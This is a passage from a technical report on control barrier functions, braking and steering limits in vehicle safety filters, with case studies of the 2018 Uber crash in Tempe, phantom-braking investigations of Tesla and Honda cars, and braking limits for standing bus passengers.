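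Ames and colleagues derived an "optimal" and a "conservative" version of the new function. The optimal version takes into account that a slowing car needs a shorter headway. The conservative version keeps demanding the headway for the car's initial speed, which makes the formula simpler. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the closing speed is w and the braking limit is a, the required gaps are

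optimal: 1.8v + (w − 1.8a)²/2a, provided that w is greater than 1.8a

conservative: 1.8v + w²/2a

For the car at 22 metres per second behind a vehicle at 10, the optimal version requires a gap of 51.3 metres and the conservative one 69.0. The comfort limit adds 11.7 metres to the basic 39.6, since a car that could brake at 7 metres per second squared would need no extra gap. The other 17.6 metres come from the simpler formula. A car between 51.3 and 69.0 metres away could keep its headway with gentle braking, but the conservative function classes it as unsafe.

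The optimal version is optimal only for a model without air resistance and rolling resistance. Leaving these out errs on the safe side, because both help a car slow down. The derivation also assumes that the car responds without delay and knows how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. If either assumption is wrong, the guarantee could be false.

Agrawal and Panagou measured how much earlier braking has to start. They simulated a similar car, also limited to 0.25 g, behind a vehicle at constant speed. A controller that used the plain headway function and clipped its output began braking after 5.0 seconds, reached the limit at 5.9 seconds and then left the safe set. Their controller, which accounted for the limit, began braking after 2.9 seconds and stayed in the safe set.

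Those 2.1 seconds are available only if the car detects the danger early enough. Braking earlier can compensate for a comfort limit when a slow vehicle is visible far ahead, but not when another car pulls out at close range.

### Staying in lane

The same reasoning applies to steering. Ames and colleagues take a lane 12 feet wide and a car 6 feet wide, which leaves about 0.9 metres on each side. Let y be the car's distance from the lane centre, measured towards the side it is drifting to, s its sideways speed and a the greatest sideways acceleration allowed. Cancelling the drift takes a distance of s²/2a, so the margin is

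h = 0.9 − y − s²/2a

From the centre of the lane, the car can recover if s is at most √(1.8a). This maximum is 2.30 metres per second with the 0.3 g limit used in the simulation, and would be 1.33 metres per second with a limit of 0.1 g. At the simulated speed of 27.7 metres per second, the car would reach the first value by pointing nearly 5 degrees away from the road's direction, and the second by pointing less than 3 degrees away.

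Suppose a gust of wind leaves a car at the lane centre drifting sideways at 1.8 metres per second. With 0.3 g of sideways acceleration to correct the drift, the car stops drifting after 0.55 metres and stays in its lane. With 0.1 g, it needs 1.65 metres and ends up 0.75 metres over the line. If the car is already 0.5 metres off centre, the fastest drift it can correct without leaving the lane falls to 1.53 metres per second at 0.3 g and 0.89 at 0.1 g.

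On a simulated curved road, the car stayed within both the 0.9-metre margin and the 0.3 g limit. The model assumes a constant forward speed and tyres whose sideways force rises in proportion to their slip, which is reasonable for gentle manoeuvres but less so near the limit of grip.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Engineers call a filter conservative if it forbids strong actions, and they also call it conservative if it lets the safety margin fall only slowly. The effects are very different, as a car approaching a stationary lorry shows. With distance d, speed v and braking limit a, the margin is h = d − v²/2a. The margin shrinks as the car moves forward and grows as the car slows, and the barrier condition works out as a minimum amount of braking:

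braking ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

The table gives the results for a car travelling at 20 metres per second.

| Braking limit (m/s²) | γ (per second) | Filter starts braking at | Car can still stop from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 32.6 m | 28.6 m |
| 7 | 1 | 48.6 m | 28.6 m |
| 7 | 0.5 | 68.6 m | 28.6 m |
| 2 | 5 | 104 m | 100 m |
| 2 | 1 | 120 m | 100 m |

A lower γ makes the filter step in earlier but doesn't change the set of recoverable states. On the boundary of that set, γh is zero for any γ, so the filter requires full braking, which is available. A lower braking limit moves the boundary. If the lorry comes into view at 60 metres, the car with a limit of 7 and a γ of 0.5 starts braking at a mild 1.5 metres per second squared and stops in time. With a γ of 1, the filter doesn't need to act yet. The car with a limit of 2 hits the lorry at 46 kilometres an hour, whatever the value of γ.

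A cautious γ therefore passes the no-loss test, provided that h is valid for the actions allowed, but it makes the car slow down for distant obstacles. Ames and colleagues point out that earlier work often required the margin never to fall, which amounts to setting γ to zero. The car in the table would then have to brake fully even a kilometre from the lorry. Their condition relaxes this requirement inside the safe set but keeps it at the boundary.

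When h is not valid for the allowed actions, whether the program has a solution can depend on the choice of rate. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2020) simulated a car that had to stay at least 10 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 13.9 metres per second, with braking limited to 0.4 g. Acceleration changes the gap only through the speed, so the filter applies the barrier condition twice, with rates p₁ and p₂. Close to the vehicle ahead, the resulting condition could require braking harder than 0.4 g.

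Their repair was an extra speed limit that keeps the car out of states where the conflict can occur:

v ≤ 13.9 + 0.4g(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁p₂)

With rates of 1 and 2 per second, the speed limit is 19.8 metres per second, below the car's target of 24. With rates of 0.5 and 1, it rises to 25.7, which is above the target. The more cautious rates let the car drive faster because the filter starts braking sooner and never needs more than the maximum braking allowed. Xiao and colleagues stress that the speed limit is sufficient but not necessary, so a car above it may still avoid the conflict.

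They also tested a barrier function based on braking distance, like the one in the cruise-control example, and found that its program could still become infeasible. In continuous time, braking at the limit always satisfies that function's condition, so the likely cause is that the simulated controller held each action for a tenth of a second. If the car overshoots the boundary even slightly in that time, h becomes negative and the condition requires more braking than the limit allows. A real controller also works in steps, so it needs a small reserve of distance or braking force to absorb such errors.

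### Which limit should give way

If a program might have no solution, the designer has to choose in advance which condition to relax. The speed target is the obvious first candidate, and it was the only condition Ames and colleagues relaxed. Their second controller enforced the comfort limit as strictly as the headway. This worked because the simulation started in a state from which gentle braking was enough.

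A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second might cut in 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 22. The optimal function requires 51.3 metres, so the car can't keep its headway while braking within the comfort limit of 0.25 g. If the filter can exceed that limit at a high penalty, and the designer bases the barrier function on the 7 metres per second squared that the brakes can deliver, a filter with a γ of 1 requires braking at 3.7 metres per second squared. That is about 1.2 above the comfort limit, and the passengers feel it for as long as the car needs it. If the filter can relax the headway requirement instead, braking stays within the comfort limit but the car gets too close. This leaves an uncomfortably short gap behind a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, and would cause a crash if the vehicle were stationary.

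The designer should therefore relax comfort requirements before safety requirements, and cannot relax physical limits at all. If even full braking cannot satisfy the safety condition, the designer can add slack to that condition too, with a very large penalty, so that the program returns the action that violates it least. The controller then still works when a violation is unavoidable, although the action that violates the condition least may not be the one that does the least harm.

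Agrawal and Panagou put slack on the rate γ in their second example, a simulated 1,000-kilogram spacecraft approaching a rotating space station. The craft had to move from 100 metres away to 3 metres away while staying within 10 degrees of the docking axis, with thrusters limited to 250 newtons. Their program could raise γ, subject to a penalty, to let the craft use up its margin faster. Because γh is zero on the boundary for any γ, raising γ cannot take the craft out of its safe set, but it also cannot make the program solvable at a boundary point where it has no solution.

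### Finding a smaller set that the limits can protect

When the allowed actions cannot keep a system inside the chosen safe set, a designer can look for a smaller set within it. Agrawal and Panagou call a subset an *inner safe set* if some allowed controller can keep the system in it forever. The largest inner safe set is the viability kernel. Their method, the *input-constrained control barrier function*, finds an inner safe set that may be smaller than the viability kernel.

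The designer first picks a rate k and calculates b₁, the lowest value of dh/dt + kh that any allowed action could produce in each state. Where b₁ is zero or more, even the worst allowed action meets the barrier condition, so the system can't cross the original boundary from there. The designer keeps only the states where both h and b₁ are at least zero, then checks whether some allowed action can always stop b₁ from falling below zero. If so, these states form an inner safe set, and the filter only has to enforce the barrier condition for b₁. Otherwise, the designer repeats the procedure on b₁ to get b₂, and so on.

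In the example where x grows at the rate x + u, the worst action is u = 1. Setting k = 2 gives b₁ = 3 − 3x, so the inner safe set is x ≤ 1, which is exactly the viability kernel. Setting k = 1 gives x ≤ 0.5, which is safe but excludes some recoverable states. Setting k = 5 gives x ≤ 1.5, which fails the check because it includes unrecoverable states. The designer then needs a second round, where k = 4 shrinks the set to x ≤ 1.

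The choice of rates therefore affects how many recoverable states the designer throws away, and in larger problems nobody can find the right values by inspection. For their cruise-control example, Agrawal and Panagou used two rounds with functions they describe as arbitrary. They then searched numerically for the state in which the final condition came closest to failing, and found a positive margin of 2.33. Such a search can miss the worst state because the problem may have several local minima. The method also assumes the designer knows the equations of motion and the controller measures the state exactly. Agrawal and Panagou leave noise and modelling errors to later work.

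Mesbah and colleagues generalise the braking-distance idea more directly. They subtract from h the margin that the system would lose before a chosen emergency manoeuvre could halt the loss. For the car approaching a stationary lorry, this turns the distance d into d − v²/2a. They prove that if the manoeuvre is the best one the limits allow, the resulting safe set is the largest subset of the original that an allowed controller can protect. The manoeuvre must also be able to halt the loss in a finite time from every state in the original safe set. The previous example fails this condition because x keeps growing from any state above 1.

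A third approach is to train a neural network to find a large inner safe set. Cao, Fu and Bayen (2024), in *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints*, trained a network with two competing penalties. The first applies to states in the learned set where no allowed action meets the barrier condition, and the second grows as the set shrinks. When they added the two penalties, training tended to produce a set that either included hazardous states or was very small. Their algorithm adjusts each training step to keep the penalties in balance.

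They tested it first on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to keep within 60 degrees of upright. Almost all of the learned set lay within the viability kernel, which they could compute because the pendulum has only two state variables. The network trained on the simple sum labelled as safe many states from which the motor could not keep the pendulum within that limit. On a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, the simple sum gave a set only 14 per cent as large as theirs. Training took about 20 minutes when they sampled states around a known safe point and about five hours when they sampled the boundary.

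The larger set for the drone is an improvement only if the extra states are recoverable, and Cao and colleagues had no 12-dimensional kernel to compare it with. They could reason that a drone at rest is safe in any unobstructed position, since it can hover there, but there is no such simple check for a fast-moving drone. Even on the pendulum, "almost all" means that the filter would treat some unrecoverable states as safe, so the network does not provide the guarantee that a proven barrier function does.

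### The backup set method

The *backup set method* avoids the search for a formula by simulating a fallback policy while the system runs. As *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) describes it, the designer first chooses a fallback policy that never exceeds the action limits, and then a small *backup set* inside the original safe set. Once the system is in the backup set, the fallback policy keeps it there for ever. At each moment the filter predicts where the fallback would take the system over the next T seconds. A state counts as safe if the predicted path stays in the original safe set and ends in the backup set. The quadratic program then picks, from the actions that preserve this property, the one closest to the agent's proposal.

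The states that pass the test belong to the fallback-recoverable set, and a longer prediction lets more of that set pass. In one example from Gacsi and colleagues, a quantity x grows at the rate x³ + u, with u between −0.5 and 0.75, and must stay between −1 and 1. Their backup set contains only the states between −0.22 and 0.22. The limits on u allow recovery from anywhere between about −0.91 and 0.79, and a four-second prediction covers almost all of that range.

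Longer predictions take more computing time and accumulate modelling errors. The choice of fallback is also a trade-off. An aggressive fallback returns the system to safety quickly, but it reaches the action limits sooner, so the backup set where it works as designed must be smaller.

Gacsi and colleagues' main application is braking on a road with more grip on one side than the other, for example where ice covers half the lane. If every wheel brakes as hard as it can, the uneven forces twist the vehicle and may spin it. If both sides brake equally, the vehicle runs straight but leaves most of the grip on the better side unused. They simulated an 8.85-tonne vehicle travelling at 25 metres per second, with up to 18 kilonewtons of braking force available on the left and 6 on the right. Ignoring drag, full braking would stop it in about 115 metres and equal braking in about 230.

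The vehicle's sideways slip had to stay below 2.3 degrees and its rate of turn below 4.6 degrees a second, with tighter bounds when both were large. Full braking gave the shortest stop but went far beyond these bounds. An ordinary barrier filter with clipped outputs also broke them and took longer to stop. The backup filter kept the vehicle within bounds, with a somewhat longer stop than full braking.

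The best emergency action on this road was strong, uneven braking that used part of the permitted slip and rotation. A rule requiring maximum braking in every emergency would have been dangerous, and one requiring even braking for smoothness would have doubled the stopping distance. The filter needed to know the grip on each side to find the best action. The method also requires the driver's steering to change slowly. The simulation used a simple tyre model in which braking does not reduce a tyre's sideways grip. In real tyres it does, so a test on a real vehicle might give worse results.

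### Combining several safe sets

A car has to keep its distance and stay in its lane at the same time. Even if each task has a valid barrier function, there may be no action that satisfies both, because braking and steering share the same tyres' grip. Braking at 0.25 g while steering at 0.3 g takes 0.39 g of grip. On a wet road that offers only 0.35 g, each function is valid alone, but the car cannot always satisfy both. Ames and colleagues left combining their two controllers to future work. Xiao and colleagues note that when there are several safety conditions, the repairs for each must not conflict.

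Adding fallback policies can make more states recoverable, because the agent needs only one of them to work. A car at 20 metres per second that can brake at 7 metres per second squared must start braking 28.6 metres before an obstacle. If the next lane is free and wide enough to straighten up in, the car could instead move 2 metres sideways. At a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g, this takes 1.17 seconds, during which the car travels 23.3 metres. Between 23.3 and 28.6 metres from the obstacle, the car is therefore too close to stop but can still avoid it by steering. If steering is limited to 0.1 g, the same move takes 40.4 metres, so it adds no recoverable states.

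The advantage of steering over braking grows with speed, because braking distance rises with the square of speed and steering distance only in proportion to it. At 30 metres per second, the car needs 64.3 metres to stop. To steer around the obstacle, it needs 35.0 metres at 0.3 g or 60.6 metres at 0.1 g. A comfort limit that lowers steering from 0.3 g to 0.1 g therefore makes little difference in town, but on a motorway it means the car must start steering about 25 metres earlier.

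A filter that can keep either braking or steering available cannot put both options into one quadratic program, because such a program requires every condition to hold at once. It can solve one program that keeps braking available and another that keeps steering available, then use the answer closer to the agent's proposed action. Averaging the two answers would be a mistake, because a car that half brakes and half swerves may neither stop in time nor clear the obstacle.

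## Road records: the 2018 Tempe crash and the cost of false braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software limited how hard and how abruptly it could brake, and it delayed emergency braking for a second in case the danger was not real. The US National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the car's speeds, its braking limits and a detailed timeline, which are enough to estimate the effect of each limit.

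### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An employee, the operator, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The road was dry, the street lights were on and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h).

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took the woman for | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
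| 5.6 | 44.3 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | An unknown object, standing still | No response |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer round her |
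| 1.2 | 43.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering round her was no longer possible; the software held back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | An alarm sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had been slowing before the impact for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to her.

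The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Whenever it changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or, once it had labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle, as following the lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a marked crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do so.

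### Uber's rules for emergencies

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Police put the car's braking ability on that road at 0.92 g, or 9.0 metres per second squared, so the braking limit made more than a fifth of it unavailable.

When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, although no alarm sounded to prompt them. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false hazard detections might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

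After the one-second delay, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to make a collision less severe. Waiting a second can only make matters worse when an obstacle stays put, so the car could brake hard after the delay only if the hazard had eased in the meantime.

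These rules made the car's response change abruptly at a certain distance from an obstacle. At 43 mph, a car that keeps to both limits needs about 40 metres to stop. The car would stop in time for a fallen tree 41 metres ahead, but if the tree were 39 metres ahead, it would cover 19 metres while braking was suppressed, then slow gradually and hit the tree at high speed. Braking immediately within the same limits would have cut the impact speed to about 6 mph.

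The operator was the fallback policy in this design, so the software was safe in an emergency only if the operator was watching the road and could react within about a second without warning.

### What each limit cost

The NTSB did not calculate how much the braking limits added to the force of the impact. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from the point of collision. The next table shows what braking from that moment would have achieved. Its figures are calculated from the NTSB's speeds and times, but they are not findings of the investigation.

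| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of collision |
|---|---|
| None in response to the woman (what happened) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 17 to 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | Stops 1.6 metres short |

With a jerk limit of 5, the car would have hit the woman before its brakes reached full force, so the braking limit of 7 would hardly have mattered. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so an impact at 35 mph would have had about four-fifths of the actual energy, and one at 23 mph about a third.

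The calculation ignores brake delay. The car would cover the 1.6 metres in the last row in less than a tenth of a second, and real brakes take longer than that to respond. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the near miss becomes an impact at 14 mph. The calculation also assumes that the car was coasting at the start, but it was already slowing at about 1.2 metres per second squared. Starting from that deceleration lowers the figure for the jerk limit of 5 from 35 mph to about 30 mph.

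When the software recognised the danger, the car could only just have stopped in time with its full brakes, and could no longer do so within its braking limits. The last chance to stop came about 2.2 seconds before impact within those limits and about 1.1 seconds before impact with full braking. The NTSB puts an attentive driver's last chance at around 2 seconds before impact, which looks cautious, because the car was then 38 metres away and needed only about 21 metres to stop.

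Lifting any one of Uber's three rules would have made little difference. Without the suppression, the software would have calculated immediately that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, so it would only have sounded the alarm and begun its gradual slowdown a second sooner. If Uber had kept the suppression but allowed braking to make a collision less severe, braking would have started 3.5 metres from the woman, and the car would have hit her at 37 mph even if it had immediately slowed at 7 metres per second squared. Raising only the jerk limit would not have helped either, because the car would still have waited and would not have braked hard for a collision it could not prevent. Lifting all three rules together gives the 23 mph in the table. A designer who tested the rules by removing them one at a time might conclude that none of them did any harm.

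### Perception, the operator and Uber's safety culture

The braking limits mattered only because the software recognised the danger so late. The car was 74 metres from the point of collision 3.9 seconds before impact, and steady braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, well within Uber's limits, would have stopped it in time. Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018 and told the NTSB that this version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber was simulating a crash it already knew about, but at these distances the car would have had ample room to stop if the software had recognised the danger promptly.

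The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The NTSB found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, supervising operators weakly, and doing too little to counter *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop monitoring a machine that seldom fails. It blamed all three failures on an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

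The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not name the braking rules. In a separate finding, the NTSB concluded that failing to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous. It said the one-second delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because errors are to be expected in a system under development. But it objected to combining the delay with a ban on braking to make a crash less severe, in a car that had few other protections.

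Uber had removed two of those protections itself. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but the system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because both companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

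In those 17 cases, the car avoided her without stopping, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but physical tests gave similar results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. Uber's more ambitious software therefore had weaker emergency braking than the production system it replaced.

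The other protection was a second employee in the car, but Uber stopped assigning one about five months before the crash. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record events on a tablet. Uber's cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. In less than a year of these occasional checks, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alarm because it was about to hand over control, and the operator took three seconds to respond. That was a routine handover, and people may react faster when they see a hazard. Still, the delay suggests that a distracted person could do little with an alarm that came 0.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at the start of the suppression would have given the operator only one more second. To serve as a fallback, the operator needed either much more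 warning or a second person watching.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different emergency rules. It had first shortened the suppression, testing the effect, and then removed it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the other changes. The software could now brake to reduce the severity of a collision it could not prevent, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove, after Uber moved its radars to another frequency and the two companies agreed when each system's braking command would take priority. The software also kept an object's history when its label changed, and each car again carried two people.

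Uber told investigators that hard braking caused by false alarms had not increased. This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, whereas the Tempe cars had gone up to 45 mph. With a braking limit of 7 m/s² and a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, a car needs 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and 32 metres from 45 mph. At the higher speed, the software has to decide whether an object is real from about three times as far away, often with less sensor data.

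Uber also changed several things at once. Better tracking should itself make false alarms rarer, so it could have offset an increase caused by removing the delay. The *Vehicle Automation Report* gives no mileage and no counts of false alarms from before or after the change. The result supports removing the delay on a slow, familiar route once the software tracks objects better, but it is weak evidence about a road like the one in Tempe. There is also no published evidence that the delay was necessary at 45 mph.

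### Rear-end collisions in the same fleet

Uber had reason to worry about unnecessary braking, because a car that stops abruptly may be hit from behind. Its records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which a test car was driving itself. Another vehicle hit the test car from behind in 25 of these and sideswiped it in eight. The test car hit something in only two, and in the other two passers-by damaged stationary test cars.

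The 25 rear-end collisions, about two-thirds of the total, could have happened because the cars braked abruptly, because they drove more cautiously than the drivers behind them anticipated, or because inattentive drivers ran into them at traffic lights. The NTSB does not report what the test cars were doing just before these collisions or whether anything was ahead of them. It also does not compare the figures with those for human drivers in the same traffic.

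Even a simple collision rate cannot be calculated. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. But the 37 incidents come from the whole fleet, which tested in five places, and the records do not show how many happened on that route.

It is also unclear when Uber introduced its suppression rule. If the rule was in force throughout the period, all 25 collisions happened despite it and would be weak evidence that it prevented rear-end crashes. If Uber introduced it partway through, a fall in the collision rate afterwards would be evidence in its favour. The cars recorded their own speeds and had rear-facing radars and cameras, so Uber probably had the data to determine whether the rule prevented these crashes. That would require knowing, for each collision, how hard the test car was braking, whether the danger ahead was real, and how closely the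 other vehicle was following.

The software could also have used those rear-facing sensors to judge how dangerous a false alarm would be at a given moment. Hard braking on an empty road endangers almost nobody if everyone in the car is wearing a seat belt. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so the only person on board in Tempe was the operator, who was wearing hers. The delay applied whether or not another vehicle was following.

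### Phantom braking

Drivers use the term *phantom braking* for sharp braking caused by a false alarm. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has investigated it in Tesla and Honda cars, with very different results.

The Tesla case covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026, after more than four years (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). It had counted about 25,900 incidents, roughly one for every 27 cars, with no crashes or injuries. Typically, a car on a fast road lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

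The distances involved help explain why nobody crashed. A following driver who did not slow down would gain 2 to 13 metres on the Tesla during such a slowdown. At 65 mph, a driver 1.5 seconds behind has a gap of 44 metres. If the car in front instead braked at 7 metres per second squared for three seconds, the follower would gain 32 metres and be closing at 47 mph. The danger of a false alarm therefore depends on how hard and how long the car brakes, so a system that can cancel its braking after half a second does much less harm than one that continues to a standstill.

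Complaints about the Teslas fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, although NHTSA also noticed that complaints tended to rise with publicity. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but added that this was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The investigation covered cruise control and Tesla's driver-assistance systems, and expressly excluded automatic emergency braking. It is good evidence that moderate false slowdowns seldom cause crashes, but weak evidence about the violent manoeuvres that Uber feared.

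By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints that the emergency braking system in Honda CR-V and Accord cars had activated without cause. Counting reports from all sources, it found 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. Honda responded that some customers may not have understood the system and its limitations. CBT News reported that about 3 million vehicles were under investigation and that complaints totaled 2,876.

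Comparing 47 crashes with 2,876 complaints suggests that about one false activation in 60 ends in a crash, but the true proportion is probably lower. Drivers who crash have far more reason to complain than drivers who are only startled, so many harmless activations go unreported. Some of the 47 crashes may also have had other causes, since NHTSA was still examining the allegations behind that figure.

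In January 2025 NHTSA moved another investigation to the same stage. Its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport cars. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a copy of the case file on a consumer website, lists three alleged crashes and two alleged injuries.

In April 2026, Honda won a court case brought by owners over false braking. The company welcomed the jury's decision and said the allegations did not reflect how the system commonly performed on the road (Miami Herald, 2026). Three months later, Honda offered a software fix. *Product Update*, a notice to Honda dealers, attributed possible unexpected deceleration in some 2018–2020 Accords and 2017–2019 CR-Vs to "software programming issues" (Blank, 2026). The verdict and the fix are compatible, because a fault can be real but too rare to show in a system's usual performance.

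False alarms can also leave drivers without the system's protection. Some of the owners who sued said they had stopped driving their cars, although they could have turned the braking system off with a button. A driver who turns it off has no automatic braking in a real emergency, which is a stricter limit than any Uber imposed.

These figures leave out the crashes that emergency braking prevents, so they don't show whether it does more good than harm. The first section's formula for when to act depends on both C, the harm of a false alarm, and L, the harm that braking averts. The Honda figures give a rough idea of how often false alarms end in crashes, which is part of C. For L, the head of the regulator says only that automatic emergency braking "prevents countless crashes".

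A federal standard due to take effect in September 2029 would require automatic emergency braking in new cars to work at up to 90 mph. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the date to 2031 and asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Early tests of 2025 models had shown that current systems have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Uber's software faced some of the same difficulty in Tempe, where the car was travelling at over 40 mph at night.

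*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the proposed delay unnecessary and said it further endangers road users. Almost all new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking, so the proposal would postpone only the stricter performance standard.

### Standing passengers

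Hard braking is mostly uncomfortable for a belted driver, but it can be dangerous on a city bus, where people stand without holding on. In *Comfortable and Safe Decelerations for a Self-Driving Transit Bus*, Mifsud, Ciocca and Wieber (2021) derived a braking limit for a 12-metre, 19-tonne bus with a top speed of 40 kilometres an hour. They based the limit on the point at which a standing person starts to topple.

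When a bus slows, a standing passenger's upper body tends to keep moving forwards. To stay upright without leaning or stepping, the passenger needs a combined force from the floor that acts under the feet and points towards the body's centre of mass. If the centre of mass is at height h and half the foot's length is s, the feet begin to tilt when deceleration exceeds gs/h, where g is the acceleration of gravity. With h at 1 metre and s at 0.12 metres, the limit is about 1.2 metres per second squared, roughly a sixth of the braking Uber allowed.

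Passengers can withstand harder braking than this if they lean back or take a step, but they need about a second to do so. How quickly braking builds up therefore matters as much as how strong it is, and Mifsud and colleagues spread each change in deceleration over a second. With a comfort limit of 1.23 metres per second squared, the bus takes at least ten seconds and about 56 metres to stop from 40 kilometres an hour. Braking at Uber's jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, which was too gentle for the emergency in Tempe, would take the bus past its comfort limit in a quarter of a second.

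Their controller ranks its goals. In one version, avoiding a collision comes first, staying within the comfort limit second, and maintaining speed third. If an obstacle appears 30 metres ahead of a bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour, the controller immediately brakes harder than the comfort limit allows, because gentle braking cannot stop the bus in time. For a red light far enough ahead, it brakes gently.

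Mifsud and colleagues use a second limit of 3.7 metres per second squared, beyond which they regard braking as a danger to passengers' lives. If an obstacle appears only 20 metres ahead, the bus cannot stop within that limit. By a rough calculation, it would hit the obstacle at about 14 kilometres an hour, and stopping in time would require braking at 4.2 metres per second squared. They offer designers two versions of the controller, one that avoids the collision however hard it must brake and one that never brakes harder than 3.7. They decline to choose between them. The obstacle may be a cardboard box, and a pedestrian might still jump clear, whereas up to 100 passengers cannot get out of the way. Even the limited version brakes as hard as it is allowed to in order to reduce the impact, which Uber's software did not do.

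The 1.2 figure comes from a model of a rigid person facing along the bus and holding nothing, so it estimates where balance starts to fail, not how often people fall or get hurt. Mifsud and colleagues tested the braking on a real bus, which followed the planned deceleration with a lag of about 0.2 seconds, but they did not test it on standing passengers because losing balance can be extremely dangerous. They could not say, for example, whether a short, strong burst of braking causes more falls than a longer, milder one. As evidence of the danger, they cite falls as the second leading cause of accidental death worldwide, after road traffic injuries. That ranking covers falls of every kind, so it does not show how many bus passengers are injured by hard braking.

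A bus that slows down before anyone steps into the road has less need to choose between its passengers and a pedestrian. With the same one-second changes in braking, it can stop within 20 metres from about 38 kilometres an hour if it brakes at the safety limit, and from about 23 kilometres an hour if it brakes at the comfort limit.

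## Simulation tests of comfort limits on learned driving policies

Investigators can seldom tell how much a single limit contributed to a real crash, because they cannot rerun the crash without it. A simulator can run the same traffic thousands of times with one rule changed. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to test comfort limits on acceleration, steering and jerk. The looser of their two sets of limits removed nearly all the harsh driving and lowered the share of cars that reached their destinations by only about two percentage points, but it more than tripled the share that collided.

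The drivers in these tests are *learned policies*, neural networks that turn a vehicle's observations into pedal and steering commands. They learn by trial and error, without examples of how a careful driver brakes. A policy receives a reward when its car reaches the destination and a penalty when the car collides or leaves the road.

### Why policies without limits look too safe

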